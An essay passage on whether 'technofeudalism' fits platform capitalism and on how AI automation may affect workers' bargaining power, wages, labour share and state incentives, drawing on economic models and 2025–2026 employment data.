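The comparison with serfdom does not fit people whose work AI can do. A lord who was short of peasants lost income when one left, but a company whose machines do the work would lose nothing, so it would have no reason to stop anyone from leaving. These people would be more like the outsiders in Dow and Reed's model, whom the owners of the good river sites kept out, than like serfs.

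Serfs also had things that users lack. John of Cayworth had his thirty acres and the protection of custom. Morozov points out that peasants had their own tools and animals, and that lords seldom interfered in how they farmed. An Uber driver owns his main tool, the car, but the app offers him each job and sets the price. He has less control over his working day than a villein did, but much more freedom to quit. The European Conservative's *Under the Cloud* objects that users cannot be serfs because serfs had work for life, but this makes serfdom sound kinder than it was, since a Russian landlord could sell a serf.

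### Dues and subscriptions

A monthly subscription is a poor match for a villein's dues because the customer can cancel it. The villein owed mowing and carting for as long as he held the land, and his heir owed them after him. A commission on sales is closer, because the owner takes a share of what someone else has produced.

The closest match is Russian serfdom, where landlords could change their demands whenever they liked. According to Varoufakis, Uber offers higher rates to drivers who turn down its fares, then lowers them once the drivers rely on the app. He adds that some apps for hiring nurses track the nurses' debts and offer lower pay in the days before a payment falls due. If he is right about Uber, its drivers gain by seeming harder to please than they are, much as Russian serfs gained by hiding how much they could produce. He gives no figures for how often Uber does this or how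 much pay drivers lose.

### Bondage and the cost of switching

Suppose a shop sells goods worth 10,000 a year through a platform that takes 30%. A rival platform would take only 10%, saving the shop 2,000 a year. But moving would cost the shop 6,000 because it would lose its reviews and some regular customers. If the owner plans three years ahead, the lower fee would just cover that loss, so the first platform can't charge more than 30% without losing her. After she has collected reviews for a few more years, moving would cost her 9,000, and the platform could charge 40%. This is what Varoufakis means when he argues that users build the walls around themselves.

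A serf's position was different in kind, because his lord could legally bring him back if he left. The shop owner can leave at any time if she accepts the loss, and a rival that wanted her business could offer to pay the 6,000. Bohemian lords could not legally make such an offer to another lord's serf.

When a critic named Snow objected that users can leave platforms and often do, Varoufakis replied that Marxists have never been impressed by formal freedom. This doesn't help his case much, because Marx was writing about wage workers, who may quit but must find another employer or go hungry. Marx considered this a feature of capitalism, so difficulty leaving a platform can't show that its users live under some other system.

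Varoufakis also argues that platforms don't compete the way carmakers do. TikTok didn't beat Instagram by charging less, and he likens their rivalry to lords poaching each other's peasants with better terms. But that kind of poaching helped end serfdom in England after the Black Death, so if platforms are like rival lords, they resemble the ones who failed to stop it.

The law does sometimes tie customers to a company. *Technofeudalism versus Total Capitalism*, a 2025 review essay in *American Affairs*, gives the writer Cory Doctorow's example of farmers who cannot repair their own John Deere tractors because copyright law protects the software locks in them. This is much closer to legal bondage than losing a set of reviews is, although the restriction applies to the tractor and not to the farmer.

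### Is it just capitalism?

Morozov's main objection to the feudal label is that it describes normal capitalist behaviour as something older. Marx wrote that a capitalist with no workers would still earn profit, not rent, by drawing on value that workers produce elsewhere in the economy. An automated firm can therefore be fully capitalist. Morozov thinks Google is such a firm. It produces search results, gives them away, and sells advertisers access to the people who look at them.

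To explain why Google is so profitable, Morozov compares it with the music service Spotify, which also offers a free product supported by advertisements. In 2020, Spotify lost $810 million, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned $41 billion. Spotify has to pay record companies for the music, whereas Google pays nothing to most of the publishers whose pages it lists. The comparison is useful because it gives a reason for Google's profit other than holding users captive. But it covers only two companies, and they differ in many other ways.

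Varoufakis answers that a search result is not a commodity in Marx's sense, because Google doesn't sell it. This is true but settles little, because Google does sell advertising, and its managers would make the same decisions whether Marxists classified the income as profit or rent.

Gilbert (2024), in *Techno-feudalism or Platform Capitalism?*, prefers to call the present economy a new "regime of accumulation", meaning a period in which capitalism settles into a particular way of making money, with institutions suited to it. Postwar mass production was one such regime, and Gilbert sees platform capitalism as a later one. His term allows for large changes since the Treaty of Detroit without implying that capitalism has ended. American Affairs adds that many supposedly feudal practices are familiar from capitalism's past. Mining and mill companies once paid workers in tokens that the workers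 had to spend at high prices, and French farmers protested against supermarkets' buying power in the 1960s.

Durand (2025) replies in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* that if Big Tech were doing what capitalism does best, its huge investments should have made other firms more productive. Instead, net private investment in the United States, Britain and the euro area collapsed after 2008 and has not recovered, and productivity growth has slowed since the mid-1990s. He suggests that platforms spend money to control more territory, as lords did when they built castles, and that their charges leave other firms with less to invest.

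Durand's figures show that something went wrong, but they don't show that the cause was feudal. A monopoly also tends to produce and invest less than competing firms would. Durand names inequality, finance and government policy among the other causes. The figures also stop in 2024, before much of the spending on AI.

He concedes to his critics that feudal farming was small-scale work by separate households, the exact opposite of the present economy with its worldwide networks of production. He still sees feudalism in people's dependence on the owners, the blurred line between economic and political power, and the drive to take from others by extending control.

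### Historians' doubts about the word

Medieval historians themselves dispute the term "feudalism". The French historian Marc Bloch's famous 1939 description listed a subject peasantry, a ruling class of warriors, grants of land (fiefs) in place of salaries, ties of obedience and protection between men, and divided authority. In 1974 Elizabeth Brown argued that historians should stop using the word because they used it in conflicting ways and it made messy evidence look like a neat system. Susan Reynolds went further in *Fiefs and Vassals* (1994), finding that the legal arrangements behind landholding varied widely across Europe and were often unclear. *American Affairs* notes that she also stressed the bonds between people of equal rank, which the usual picture of a pyramid under the king omits.

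These doubts most damage the idea of a general system of lords and vassals, the lesser men who held land in return for service. Varoufakis relies on that idea when he describes ordinary capitalists as vassals of the platform owners. The doubts matter less for the comparison with serfs, because the monks of Battle Abbey recorded what John of Cayworth owed, whatever later scholars called the arrangement.

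In *Neofeudalism* (2020), Dean accepted that a single European feudalism is a fiction and claimed only that capitalism has feudalising tendencies. By 2025 she was writing that "feudalism isn't just a metaphor". The earlier position is easier to defend, but it lets her pick whichever medieval features match the present.

In *We Have Always Lived Outside the Castle*, a review of Dean's book, Robert Yusef Rabiee (2026) describes a wider American fashion for the Middle Ages. One of his examples is the investor Peter Thiel's surveillance company Palantir, named after a seeing stone in Tolkien's novels. Rabiee thinks Dean's warning can work only if people understand the world they are fighting for. He also argues that some of the law and politics behind today's corporate power has been in continuous use since medieval times. If so, "neo" is the misleading part of "neofeudalism". Patelis (2024),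 in *Have I Got News for You*, objects instead that the whole debate is a romantic attempt to turn Europe's past into everyone's future.

### What the analogy predicts that monopoly does not

Varoufakis is the only one of these writers to set out a mathematical prediction about profits and rents. He divides the economy into ordinary firms, which make things, and platforms, which take rent from them. Two equations describe how their fortunes change over time (t):

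dπ/dt = a(ρ − ρ*)

dρ/dt = c(π* − π)

Here π is the profit rate of ordinary firms, ρ is the platforms' rent as a share of what they spend, and a and c are positive numbers that set how fast each rate responds. The starred values are thresholds, say 10% for profit and 20% for rent. If the economy starts with profit at 10% and rent at 25%, profit rises because rent is above its threshold. Once profit is above 10%, rent starts to fall. When rent drops below 20%, profit falls too, and when profit drops below 10%, rent recovers and the cycle begins again.

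Varoufakis expects both thresholds to fall towards zero as platforms replace paid workers with unpaid users, so that rents and profits eventually collapse together. If platforms were just monopolies, there would be no reason to expect the cycle or the collapse. But he doesn't estimate the thresholds or the speeds, and he says the analysis can't predict how long the cycles last, so almost any rise and fall would fit his theory. At one point he writes that profit falls when rent passes its threshold, but in his equation it rises. He admits that the data can hardly separate profits from rents, and regards the choice of name as "a matter of judgement, not calculation".

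A more practical test would be to see how much platforms' charges fall when leaving becomes easier. In Domar's model, a lord with plenty of land needs to keep his peasants from leaving, whereas a monopolist needs to keep rivals out. If platforms are like manors, easier exit should cut their charges sharply, even if no new rival appears. If they earn their money by offering a better product, their charges should change much less.

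Economists have run this kind of test on telephone companies. In 1993 American businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free numbers when they changed provider. Brian Viard found in 2007 that AT&T and MCI then lowered their prices, so the difficulty of leaving had been keeping prices up. A similar result for Amazon or an AI supplier would show that customers pay more because switching is difficult. It wouldn't show that the economy is feudal, since AT&T benefited in the same way and isn't considered feudal.

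A researcher would have to look at politics to find something that ordinary lock-in doesn't explain. Today's equivalent of the Bohemian ban on competing for serfs would be agreements between platforms not to accept each other's users, or laws against helping people move their data. The tractor locks are a small example of the second. Varoufakis, Dean and Durand argue from cases like these and from national statistics, but have not measured how common such restrictions are.

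Comparing China with the United States could count against Durand's argument. He thinks China is on a different path because its government controls its technology companies, while the United States is letting its companies take over public functions, including issuing money through stablecoins (private digital tokens tied to the dollar). If Chinese sellers and drivers turned out to pay platforms commissions similar to those in the United States and to find it just as hard to leave, the cause would more likely be the technology or ordinary market power than the political dominance that Durand calls feudal.

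## What happens to workers' bargaining power when machines can do the work

The owner of a platform that takes 30% of a shop's sales still needs someone to run the shop. Lords, owners of salmon weirs and car makers also needed other people's work, so the number of people who could supply it mattered to them. An employer whose machine does the whole job may need nobody, and the bargaining formula has to change to cover that case.

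### A ceiling on pay

The weaver's work was worth 100 a year to the workshop owner, she could live on 40 without the job, and an even split of the surplus gave her 70. Now suppose a loom can do the same work for a yearly cost of m. The owner won't pay her more than m, because above that price he would rather have the loom. If m is less than the value of her work, what the two of them can bargain over shrinks to m − b, and her pay becomes

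w = b + β(m − b)

Her pay no longer depends on the value of the cloth. If the cloth's price doubled, she would earn the same, because the loom would still cost m.

| Yearly cost of the loom (m) | What she could live on without the job (b) | Her pay, with an even split |
|---|---|---|
| No loom exists | 40 | 70 |
| 80 | 40 | 60 |
| 50 | 40 | 45 |
| 30 | 40 | No job |
| 30 | 20 | 25 |

In the example for Leduc and Liu's model, a loom that costs 80 cut the worker's pay from 70 to 60 even though the owner never installed it. If the loom costs 30, he does install it, because she would rather live on the 40 she has without the job than work for less than 30.

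But much of that 40 may be what another workshop would have paid her. Once the other workshops have the loom too, none of them will offer 40. If all she has left is a garden and some help from her family, together worth 20, the owner can hire her again for 25. A cheap machine can therefore leave her either unemployed or badly paid, depending on what she has to fall back on. If a state payment kept b at 40, she would have no job at the workshop but would be 15 better off than if she worked there for 25.

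Skill at bargaining also matters less as the loom gets cheaper. With b at 20 and a loom that costs 100, raising β from 0.1 to 0.9 would lift her pay from 28 to 92. With a loom that costs 30, the same change would lift it only from 21 to 29. A union can win its members a larger share of the gap between m and b, but when the gap is small, a larger share adds little to their pay.

The bargaining formula assumes that a loom weaves as well as a weaver does and that anyone can buy as many looms as they like. It predicted Austrian wages badly, but its ceiling on wages is more reliable than the rest, because the ceiling requires only that employers compare the cost of a weaver with the cost of a loom.

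### When AI raises the value of other work

A physiotherapist spends half her day writing notes. When software writes them instead, she treats more patients, and the value of her work to the clinic rises from 100 to 160 after the cost of the software. If her best alternative to this job, b, is worth 40, and she and the clinic evenly split the value above that, her pay rises from 70 to 100. If other clinics also want her more and b rises to 80, she earns 120.

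Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, use a model that divides workers into three groups by their relation to AI. The first group does work that AI can replace, such as translation, customer service and routine coding. The second group, which includes machine-learning engineers, builds AI but could also work elsewhere. The third group, which includes doctors, teachers and managers, neither does work that AI can replace nor builds AI.

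As AI improves, its price falls, and so does the pay of workers it can replace. AI builders' pay rises faster than national income because every other industry has to compete with AI companies for them. Doctors' and teachers' pay rises in line with national income. If their combined share stays at 30% and national income grows by 50% while their numbers stay the same, each of them earns 50% more. The ratio between AI builders' pay and replaceable workers' pay depends only on how productive AI is, not on the size of each group.

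The model's favorable prediction for doctors and teachers is its least secure result, because it assumes that their numbers stay fixed and that AI never learns to do their work. In reality, displaced translators would look for work in schools and clinics, much as people who lost factory jobs moved into services and kept pay there low.

Jackson and Kanik find that a monopoly in AI would slow the fall in replaceable workers' pay. If a single supplier charges 50 for a loom that costs 30 to provide, the weaver still earns 45. The high charges that some writers call feudal would therefore protect people who compete with AI, although total output would be lower. Early on, the monopolist's profit would be too small to compensate everyone who lost income, so the government would have to tax the AI builders' pay as well.

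### How far wages could fall

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) define AGI as AI that can do every task people can do. They study the approach to it as a race between automation and the building of machines. They assume that some tasks are harder to automate than others, that producing a good requires all of the tasks, and that machines can do each task either completely or not at all.

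Suppose there are 100 equally important tasks, 100 workers, and machines that can do the work of 300 people. If machines can do 50 of the tasks, each of those gets the equivalent of six people, while each of the other 50 gets two. The shortage of human labor limits output, so wages are high. If machines can do 90 tasks and people do only the other 10, each of those 10 gets ten people, while each automated task gets the equivalent of only 3.3. Output is higher if 60 of the workers move to tasks that machines can also do, so that every task gets the equivalent of four people. Those 60 earn what machines earn for the same work, and since any of them would take one of the other 40 jobs if it paid more, everyone's pay falls to that level.

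Wages recover only when the machines have more capacity than 900 people, because workers are then the scarcer resource again. Pay can therefore collapse long before machines can do everything, and later recover. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages collapse after a burst of automation but recover after about nine years because some hard tasks remain. In another, machines can do every task within five years. Wages collapse after about three years and never recover, although output grows much faster than today.

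Wages do worse if something other than labour is in fixed supply. Korinek and Suh add to their model a fixed resource, such as land or minerals, that receives 10% of income. Wages in their model then peak after about ten years, even if some tasks always remain for people, because the fixed resource discourages investment in new machines and automation outpaces that investment.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that once AI can do all valuable work, the ceiling m is set by the value of the computing power, or compute, needed to replace a person. If an hour of an accountant's work takes 10 units of compute, and each unit would add $3 to output elsewhere, she saves the economy $30 an hour. Her wage settles there rather than falling to zero, because the compute has other uses.

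Before AI could do her work, she might have earned far more than $30, because a shortage of her skill was limiting what everyone else could produce. She loses that extra pay once AI can do the last of her tasks. If compute is scarce, the economy adopts AI gradually and her pay adjusts smoothly. If compute is plentiful and researchers suddenly find a way to automate the task, her pay drops at once.

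In Restrepo's model, wages hold steady while the economy grows, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. If replacing all human work would take 100 units of compute, labour receives half of all income when the economy has 100 units, 10% when it has 900 and 1% when it has 9,900. People could still do some work in crafts, hospitality and live performance, but only because they would do it for less than the compute would cost.

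Restrepo also finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. He argues that they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so the market can't pay them less in total than they would earn there. In the formula, this is an outside option that nobody can take away. Commoners in Dow and Reed's model had no such protection, because other groups had closed off the good land. A zone without AI would need farmland, energy and minerals, and Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if the people in it have to bid for them against AI companies. Even if workers' total pay didn't fall, an individual accountant could still lose a great deal.

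Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, call the benefit to workers "much less assured". They point out that he compares full automation with no automation at all, whereas today's workers already use many machines and could lose from further automation. They also doubt that machines will soon be cheap enough to do everything, since AI that can do a task may still cost more than a person. They cite an estimate that, even if automation costs halved every year, employing people would still make sense for decades in some tasks that computer vision could already do.

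Their argument about cost is stronger than their argument about ability, because the evidence about ability is out of date. They noted that the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, was 16%, against 62% for the average person, but the best models have since scored far above 16%.

Two other papers keep Restrepo's framework and look for human work that stays scarce. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that physical tasks cost more to automate than mental ones, and finds that people can keep a share of income by doing them. This would help electricians more than accountants, and only until robots became cheap. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the limit on growth is the cost of having people check what AI produces, so growth would still depend on human work. Checking would give workers bargaining power only if employers, courts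 or customers insisted on a human check and AI could not do it well enough itself.

Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, makes the bleakest and least convincing prediction, that human wages fall to zero as companies replace workers. In his first model, the wage is proportional to L^(β−1), where L is the number of workers and β, unrelated to bargaining here, is a number between 0 and 1. The exponent is negative, so the wage rises without limit as L shrinks toward zero. With β = 0.5, cutting the workforce from 100 to 1 multiplies the wage by ten. His equations describe an economy that can't produce anything without people, and he gets a wage of zero only by assuming it separately.

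### What carries over from the older regimes

| Historical result | What it depended on | Does it hold when machines do the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza hunters could not turn meat into power | Neighbours could see and take the meat, and another camp would feed them | Not for AI services, since the owner can close an account; partly for models that anyone can download |
| Owners of good salmon sites lived off outsiders' labour | A few people could guard the site, and life outside was poor | The guarding holds for chips and data centres, but the owners may have no use for the outsiders' labour |
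| Russian lords bound peasants to estates | Workers were scarce and other lords would bid for them | No, except for people with skills that AI lacks |
| English workers won higher pay after the plague | There were too few workers, and employers could not stop competing | Only for work that machines can't do |
| Car workers won rising pay from General Motors | A few strikers could stop production, and the company could not replace them | Less and less in automated plants; more so where the machines themselves depend on people |
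| Large firms promoted their own workers | Firms wanted to keep the people they had trained | Less, if AI does the junior jobs in which people used to learn |

Machines that can do a labourer's work have much the same effect as crowding did in Domar's model, where it made serfdom pointless and left the lord to live on rent. On the crowded estate in the earlier example, one more peasant added 50 to output and needed 50 to live. If a machine could do his work for 30 a year, the lord would add machines until one more added only 30 to output. One more peasant would then also add only 30, so nobody could earn a living by working there.

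Medieval peasants had some protection that workers lack when machines can do their work. A lord who paid too little for people to survive on would soon run out of tenants, so wages could not stay below subsistence in the long run. An owner whose machines work the fields loses nothing when the labourers leave or die.

Who collects the rent depends on what remains scarce. Chips earn very high returns while they are in short supply, but Korinek and Suh point out that companies can build more of them, so after a possibly long adjustment, compute could earn the same return as any other capital. The supply of land and minerals is harder to increase. Owners of AI infrastructure could therefore be rich because they own a great deal of ordinary, productive capital or because they can stop others from building rival data centres, and only in the second case would they collect something like a lord's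 rent.

Coercion might survive for a small group of workers. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, employers use more force when they want more effort, so they would have reason to coerce only the workers AI can't replace. A contract that stops an engineer from joining a competitor is a mild modern form of this coercion. Such a contract wouldn't hurt a translator whose work AI can do, because no competitor would be offering her a job.

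AI also affects who can hold up production. *Gradual Disempowerment* lists the loss of union leverage among the ways people would lose influence over the economy, because employers could use AI workers instead. At Flint, though, a few thousand strikers had leverage because they held the dies that the rest of the company needed. People who build chip factories, repair power lines or maintain data centres could have similar leverage as long as robots can't do their jobs. Unions can also bargain before the machines are good enough to replace their members. McGurk and Khachaturov mention the Writers Guild of America West, which won rules on disclosing AI material and limits on requiring writers to use AI.

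Hadza-style sharing would need the most support to work in an AI economy. A neighbour can take a portion of a carcass but can't take a portion of a data centre's income. A government could tax that income, but the protection this gives depends on the government's reason for collecting the tax for people whose work nobody needs.

### A premium for being human

McGurk and Khachaturov expect a barbell-shaped economy, with the owners of AI infrastructure at one end and a smaller group of people whose customers pay extra because a human did the work at the other. Ordinary knowledge workers, in the middle, would lose the pay that came from being scarce.

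McGurk and Khachaturov identify three sources of this "human-provenance premium". A therapist's patients pay partly for another person's attention. A potter's customers pay for an object that someone made by hand. A lawyer's clients pay for somebody who will take responsibility if the advice is wrong. These workers can use AI without losing the premium if human judgment or attention remains part of what the buyer is paying for.

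In the bargaining formula, a premium for human-made goods raises the most an employer could pay a worker. If cloth from a loom costs 30 and customers pay 30 more for cloth that a person wove, the workshop could pay the weaver up to 60. If her outside option, b, is 40 and the two sides split the surplus evenly, she would earn 50 instead of losing her job.

She also has to prove that she wove it. McGurk and Khachaturov give the condition

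c_A > π > c_H

where π is the premium, c_H is what it costs a person to document human work, and c_A is what it costs a seller of machine-made goods to fake it, including fines and lost reputation. With a premium of 30, a certificate that costs the weaver 10 is worth buying, and fakery that costs 50 isn't. If better imitation cuts the cost of faking to 20, machine owners will fake the label, buyers will stop trusting it, and the premium will disappear. AI makes the premium more valuable and easier to steal at the same time, which is why McGurk and Khachaturov want governments to treat verification as basic infrastructure for workers.

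They are candid about how much of this is unproven. Their own assessment of their claims runs as follows.

| Claim | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| AI makes standardised mental work cheaper | Supported as a mechanism |
| Ordinary knowledge workers lose the pay that scarcity brought | Plausible, but not directly shown |
| Buyers pay more for goods with a human label | Supported in limited areas |
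| Demand for human work rises as its price rises, as it can for luxury goods | A prediction, with no direct systematic evidence |
| Proof of human work strengthens workers' bargaining power | A policy argument that few have tested |

The third claim has the best experimental support. In an auction study by Graelin Mandel and Alex Imas, people valued artworks less when they believed AI was involved, and even a little AI involvement caused a large drop. This suggests that buyers see human origin as all or nothing, which would hurt the many artists who use AI for part of their work.

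Restrepo doubts that the human touch will protect many jobs. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human manner. Thompson and colleagues reply that some goods have no machine equivalent, such as sport, which people watch to see other people struggle and succeed. Both are right about their own examples, because parents want a healthy child, while sports fans want to see people compete. The premium for human work is therefore safest where customers are paying for a person's involvement itself, but few people make a living from such work.

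The main weakness of the barbell idea is that its human end may be small. If infrastructure owners received 40% of national income and spent a tenth of it on verified human work, they would spend 4% of national income. If wages made up the other 60%, that spending would pay about 7% of workers an average wage. Other people would buy human work too, but McGurk and Khachaturov expect that the squeezed middle could not afford much of it. They accept that the premium might support few jobs, and describe the barbell as a distribution of value, not of employment. They also note that women, migrants and low-paid workers do much of the care work that could command a premium, and may be the least able to collect it.

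### States that need neither workers nor taxpayers

Governments could make up for low wages by taxing the machines' owners and paying everyone else, but *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governments may stop wanting to. States have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which encouraged rulers to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator depends on police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did the work, generated the taxable income and replaced soldiers and police, citizens could still vote, but the state would lose much less by ignoring them.

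The closest existing examples are rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and depend less on taxing their people. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), argues that AGI will create the same problem in rich countries, and that powerful people and institutions will lose their reason to invest in ordinary people.

The effect on taxes could be large. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of national income:

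(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. With ε at 0.5, raising α from 0.4 to 0.9 cuts the maximum tax revenue from 46% of national income to about 10%. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on the use of AI models, which the government would collect where customers use them. This could fund the budget, but it would not make the government depend on workers again.

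History only partly supports the claim that states serve the people they need. In the sixteenth century, Moscow badly needed peasants to feed its cavalry and pay its taxes, so it forbade them to leave. When rulers needed people, those people gained rights if they could withhold their work or go elsewhere, and were otherwise forced into bondage. A state that no longer needed workers would also lose that reason to hold them in bondage.

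The comparison with oil states is also less grim about incomes than people who use it often suggest. Irwin and colleagues write that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong. Saudi citizens pay no income tax on their wages and receive free health care, and many have government jobs, but they lack political power. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and its government saves the revenue in a public fund. The oil states therefore suggest that the danger to citizens' influence is greater than the danger to their incomes, and that the institutions a country has when the money arrives matter a great deal.

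Workers displaced by machines can't threaten to strike, but in a democracy they can still vote. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a 2026 essay, predicts a serious political backlash if American unemployment rises by two percentage points and the public blames AI. It relies on an estimate that each extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about a point, and admits that the two-point threshold is a guess. It also argues that AI companies can't settle the matter in advance by offering shorter working weeks or public wealth funds, because lasting social bargains come from pressure by the people affected. Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal followed that pattern, but American workers in the 1930s could shut down factories by striking as well as vote.

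### The landowners who lost their lead

Anyone who predicts that today's owners will rule permanently has to explain why Europe's landed aristocracy lost its position. In 1750 a small class of British landowners held most of the country's productive wealth and controlled Parliament. They should have been able to buy the new industries, but by the early twentieth century industrialists and financiers had overtaken most of them without a revolution.

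Growth in new kinds of wealth was enough to end landowners' dominance. Suppose land worth 100 grows in value by 1% a year, while factories worth 10 grow by 5%. After 60 years the land is worth 182 and the factories 187. The landowners are richer than before, but they no longer own most of the wealth. Some could have sold their fields to buy shares in factories, but nobody knew in advance which factories would succeed, and many of the successful ones grew from small loans and their own profits, without landowners' money. Cheap American grain also cut farm rents from the 1870s.

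Owners of today's data centres could lose their lead in the same way if a new kind of chip or a cheaper way of running AI made their equipment less valuable. But landowners whose holdings remained scarce, such as coal seams or central London, did very well out of industry, so the lesson for AI depends on which assets it makes more valuable.

The fall of the aristocracy did not by itself help workers. Factory owners replaced landlords as the people workers bargained with, and workers eventually gained because factories needed thousands of them in one place. An AI company that displaced today's leading companies might employ even fewer people than they do.

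### The weavers' precedent

The history of British handloom weavers roughly illustrates both halves of the bargaining formula. In the late eighteenth century, machines began to spin yarn cheaply, but there was no good machine for weaving it, so weavers became the bottleneck and their pay rose. The trade was easy to learn, so high pay drew in labourers and migrants, and the number of weavers passed 200,000. Their earnings fell by more than half between about 1805 and 1820, when Britain still had only around 14,000 power looms. Competition among weavers caused much of this decline before machines did. As power looms spread over the next two decades, they steadily lowered the most that weavers could earn, and the trade collapsed.

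Irwin and colleagues blame the weavers' losses on weak bargaining power. The weavers tried to strengthen their position by asking Parliament for a minimum wage, which it refused in 1808, and the law restricted unions until 1824. But a union that raised pay in the 1830s would also have given employers more reason to buy power looms.

Workers in other trades also waited a long time to benefit. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. He called this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Much of the gain went to profits, which owners invested in more factories. From the mid-19th century, wages grew roughly in line with output.

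The mechanization of weaving is a closer precedent for AI than foragers, serfs or postwar car workers. The workers were legally free, the economy was growing, and machines were taking over work that people had done. It also counts against the barbell, as McGurk and Khachaturov acknowledge, because factory competition drove down craftsmen's earnings and most of them earned no premium for working by hand. They reply that AI also competes in markets where buyers care who made a thing. Cloth eventually became such a market, and some people now pay extra for handwoven fabric, but it supports only a tiny fraction as many weavers as worked in 1820.

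The Industrial Revolution is weakest as a precedent for the recovery in wages. British factories created new jobs that machines could not do, so owners had to hire people to expand. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages recover after a burst of automation for a similar reason, but not if machines can learn the new tasks as quickly as the old ones. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* also treats the Industrial Revolution as the closest comparison, and notes that the political adjustment took most of a century and involved mass protest, unions and new parties. Many working men in British towns first got the vote in 1867, after handloom weaving had almost disappeared from the cotton trade.

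## What data from 2025 and 2026 show about workers' position

The handloom weavers' trade took decades to collapse. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the evidence on AI covers only about four years, and most of it comes from the United States. Four years is long enough to see whether some of the older mechanisms have started to operate, but not how far they will go.

### Young workers in jobs that AI can do

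The most detailed data on people starting their careers comes from the payroll records used in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The records are from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The study followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. It sorted occupations into five groups, using ratings of how many of each job's tasks a language model could help with or do.

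Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left young people's employment in the exposed groups about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed groups had 89 instead of 110. About half of this gap comes from the decline in the exposed groups and half from the growth in the others.

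News reports in October 2026 still quoted a fall of 16%, which comes from the November 2025 version of the study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). That version used a different method, which adjusted for changes affecting a whole firm, so the two figures aren't comparable. By the simpler method, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and has widened by about four percentage points in a year.

Older workers in the same occupations show no such gap. Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of jobs it rose by about 4%. Firms reduced their young staff mostly by hiring fewer people, without laying off more, and base pay hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it as an aid.

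Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all this. Exposed and unexposed jobs had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they compare jobs that need similar levels of education. It is also larger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and high rates don't obviously explain why the losses fell on young workers in jobs where AI replaces tasks. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their own summary of the research, they add that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation.

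Household survey data are less worrying. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines June, July and August 2026, when new graduates are looking for work. Their unemployment rate was not unusually high for the summer, and it had not risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either.

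Both results can be right. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a hotel instead is missing from the programming jobs in the payroll data, but she doesn't count as unemployed in Fairlie and Wu's data. Household surveys also include far fewer young graduates than ADP's records, so they might not show a modest rise in unemployment. An earlier Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or hours in exposed occupations, but its data end in 2024, before AI systems could carry out long tasks on their own. AI is probably responsible for some of the 19%, but nobody has shown how much.

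Base pay in exposed jobs shows no sign of falling at every age as AI gets cheaper, which is what would happen if young programmers were in the weavers' position. The pattern looks more like German factories after the robots arrived, where existing staff kept their jobs and firms hired fewer young people. In job-ladder terms, employers are closing the port of entry. If this continues, they may be short of experienced people in ten years, which would strengthen the position of those who got in before 2022, unless AI can do the senior jobs too by then.

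### A shortage of workers without a rise in pay

By one measure, American labour is scarce. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026 and that the labour force had shrunk by a million people in a year. One economist he quotes thinks the country is at or near full employment, with hardly anyone left to hire.

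After the Black Death, English wages rose despite a law against it, because landlords had empty farms and bid for tenants. American employers are now competing less for workers. They cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add 90,000. Hourly pay rose 3.0% in the year to November while prices rose 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought slightly less than a year before. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, describes the market as "low hire, low fire". Workers in such a market are fairly safe in their jobs but have fewer outside offers to use in asking for a raise.

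### The labour share

The official labour share for nonfarm businesses has reached its lowest level since the series began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated it at 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026, then revised it to 52.7%.

| Quarter | Labour share | Hourly pay and benefits after inflation, change over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 53.8% | +1.3% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% | −0.1% |
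| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% | +0.7% |

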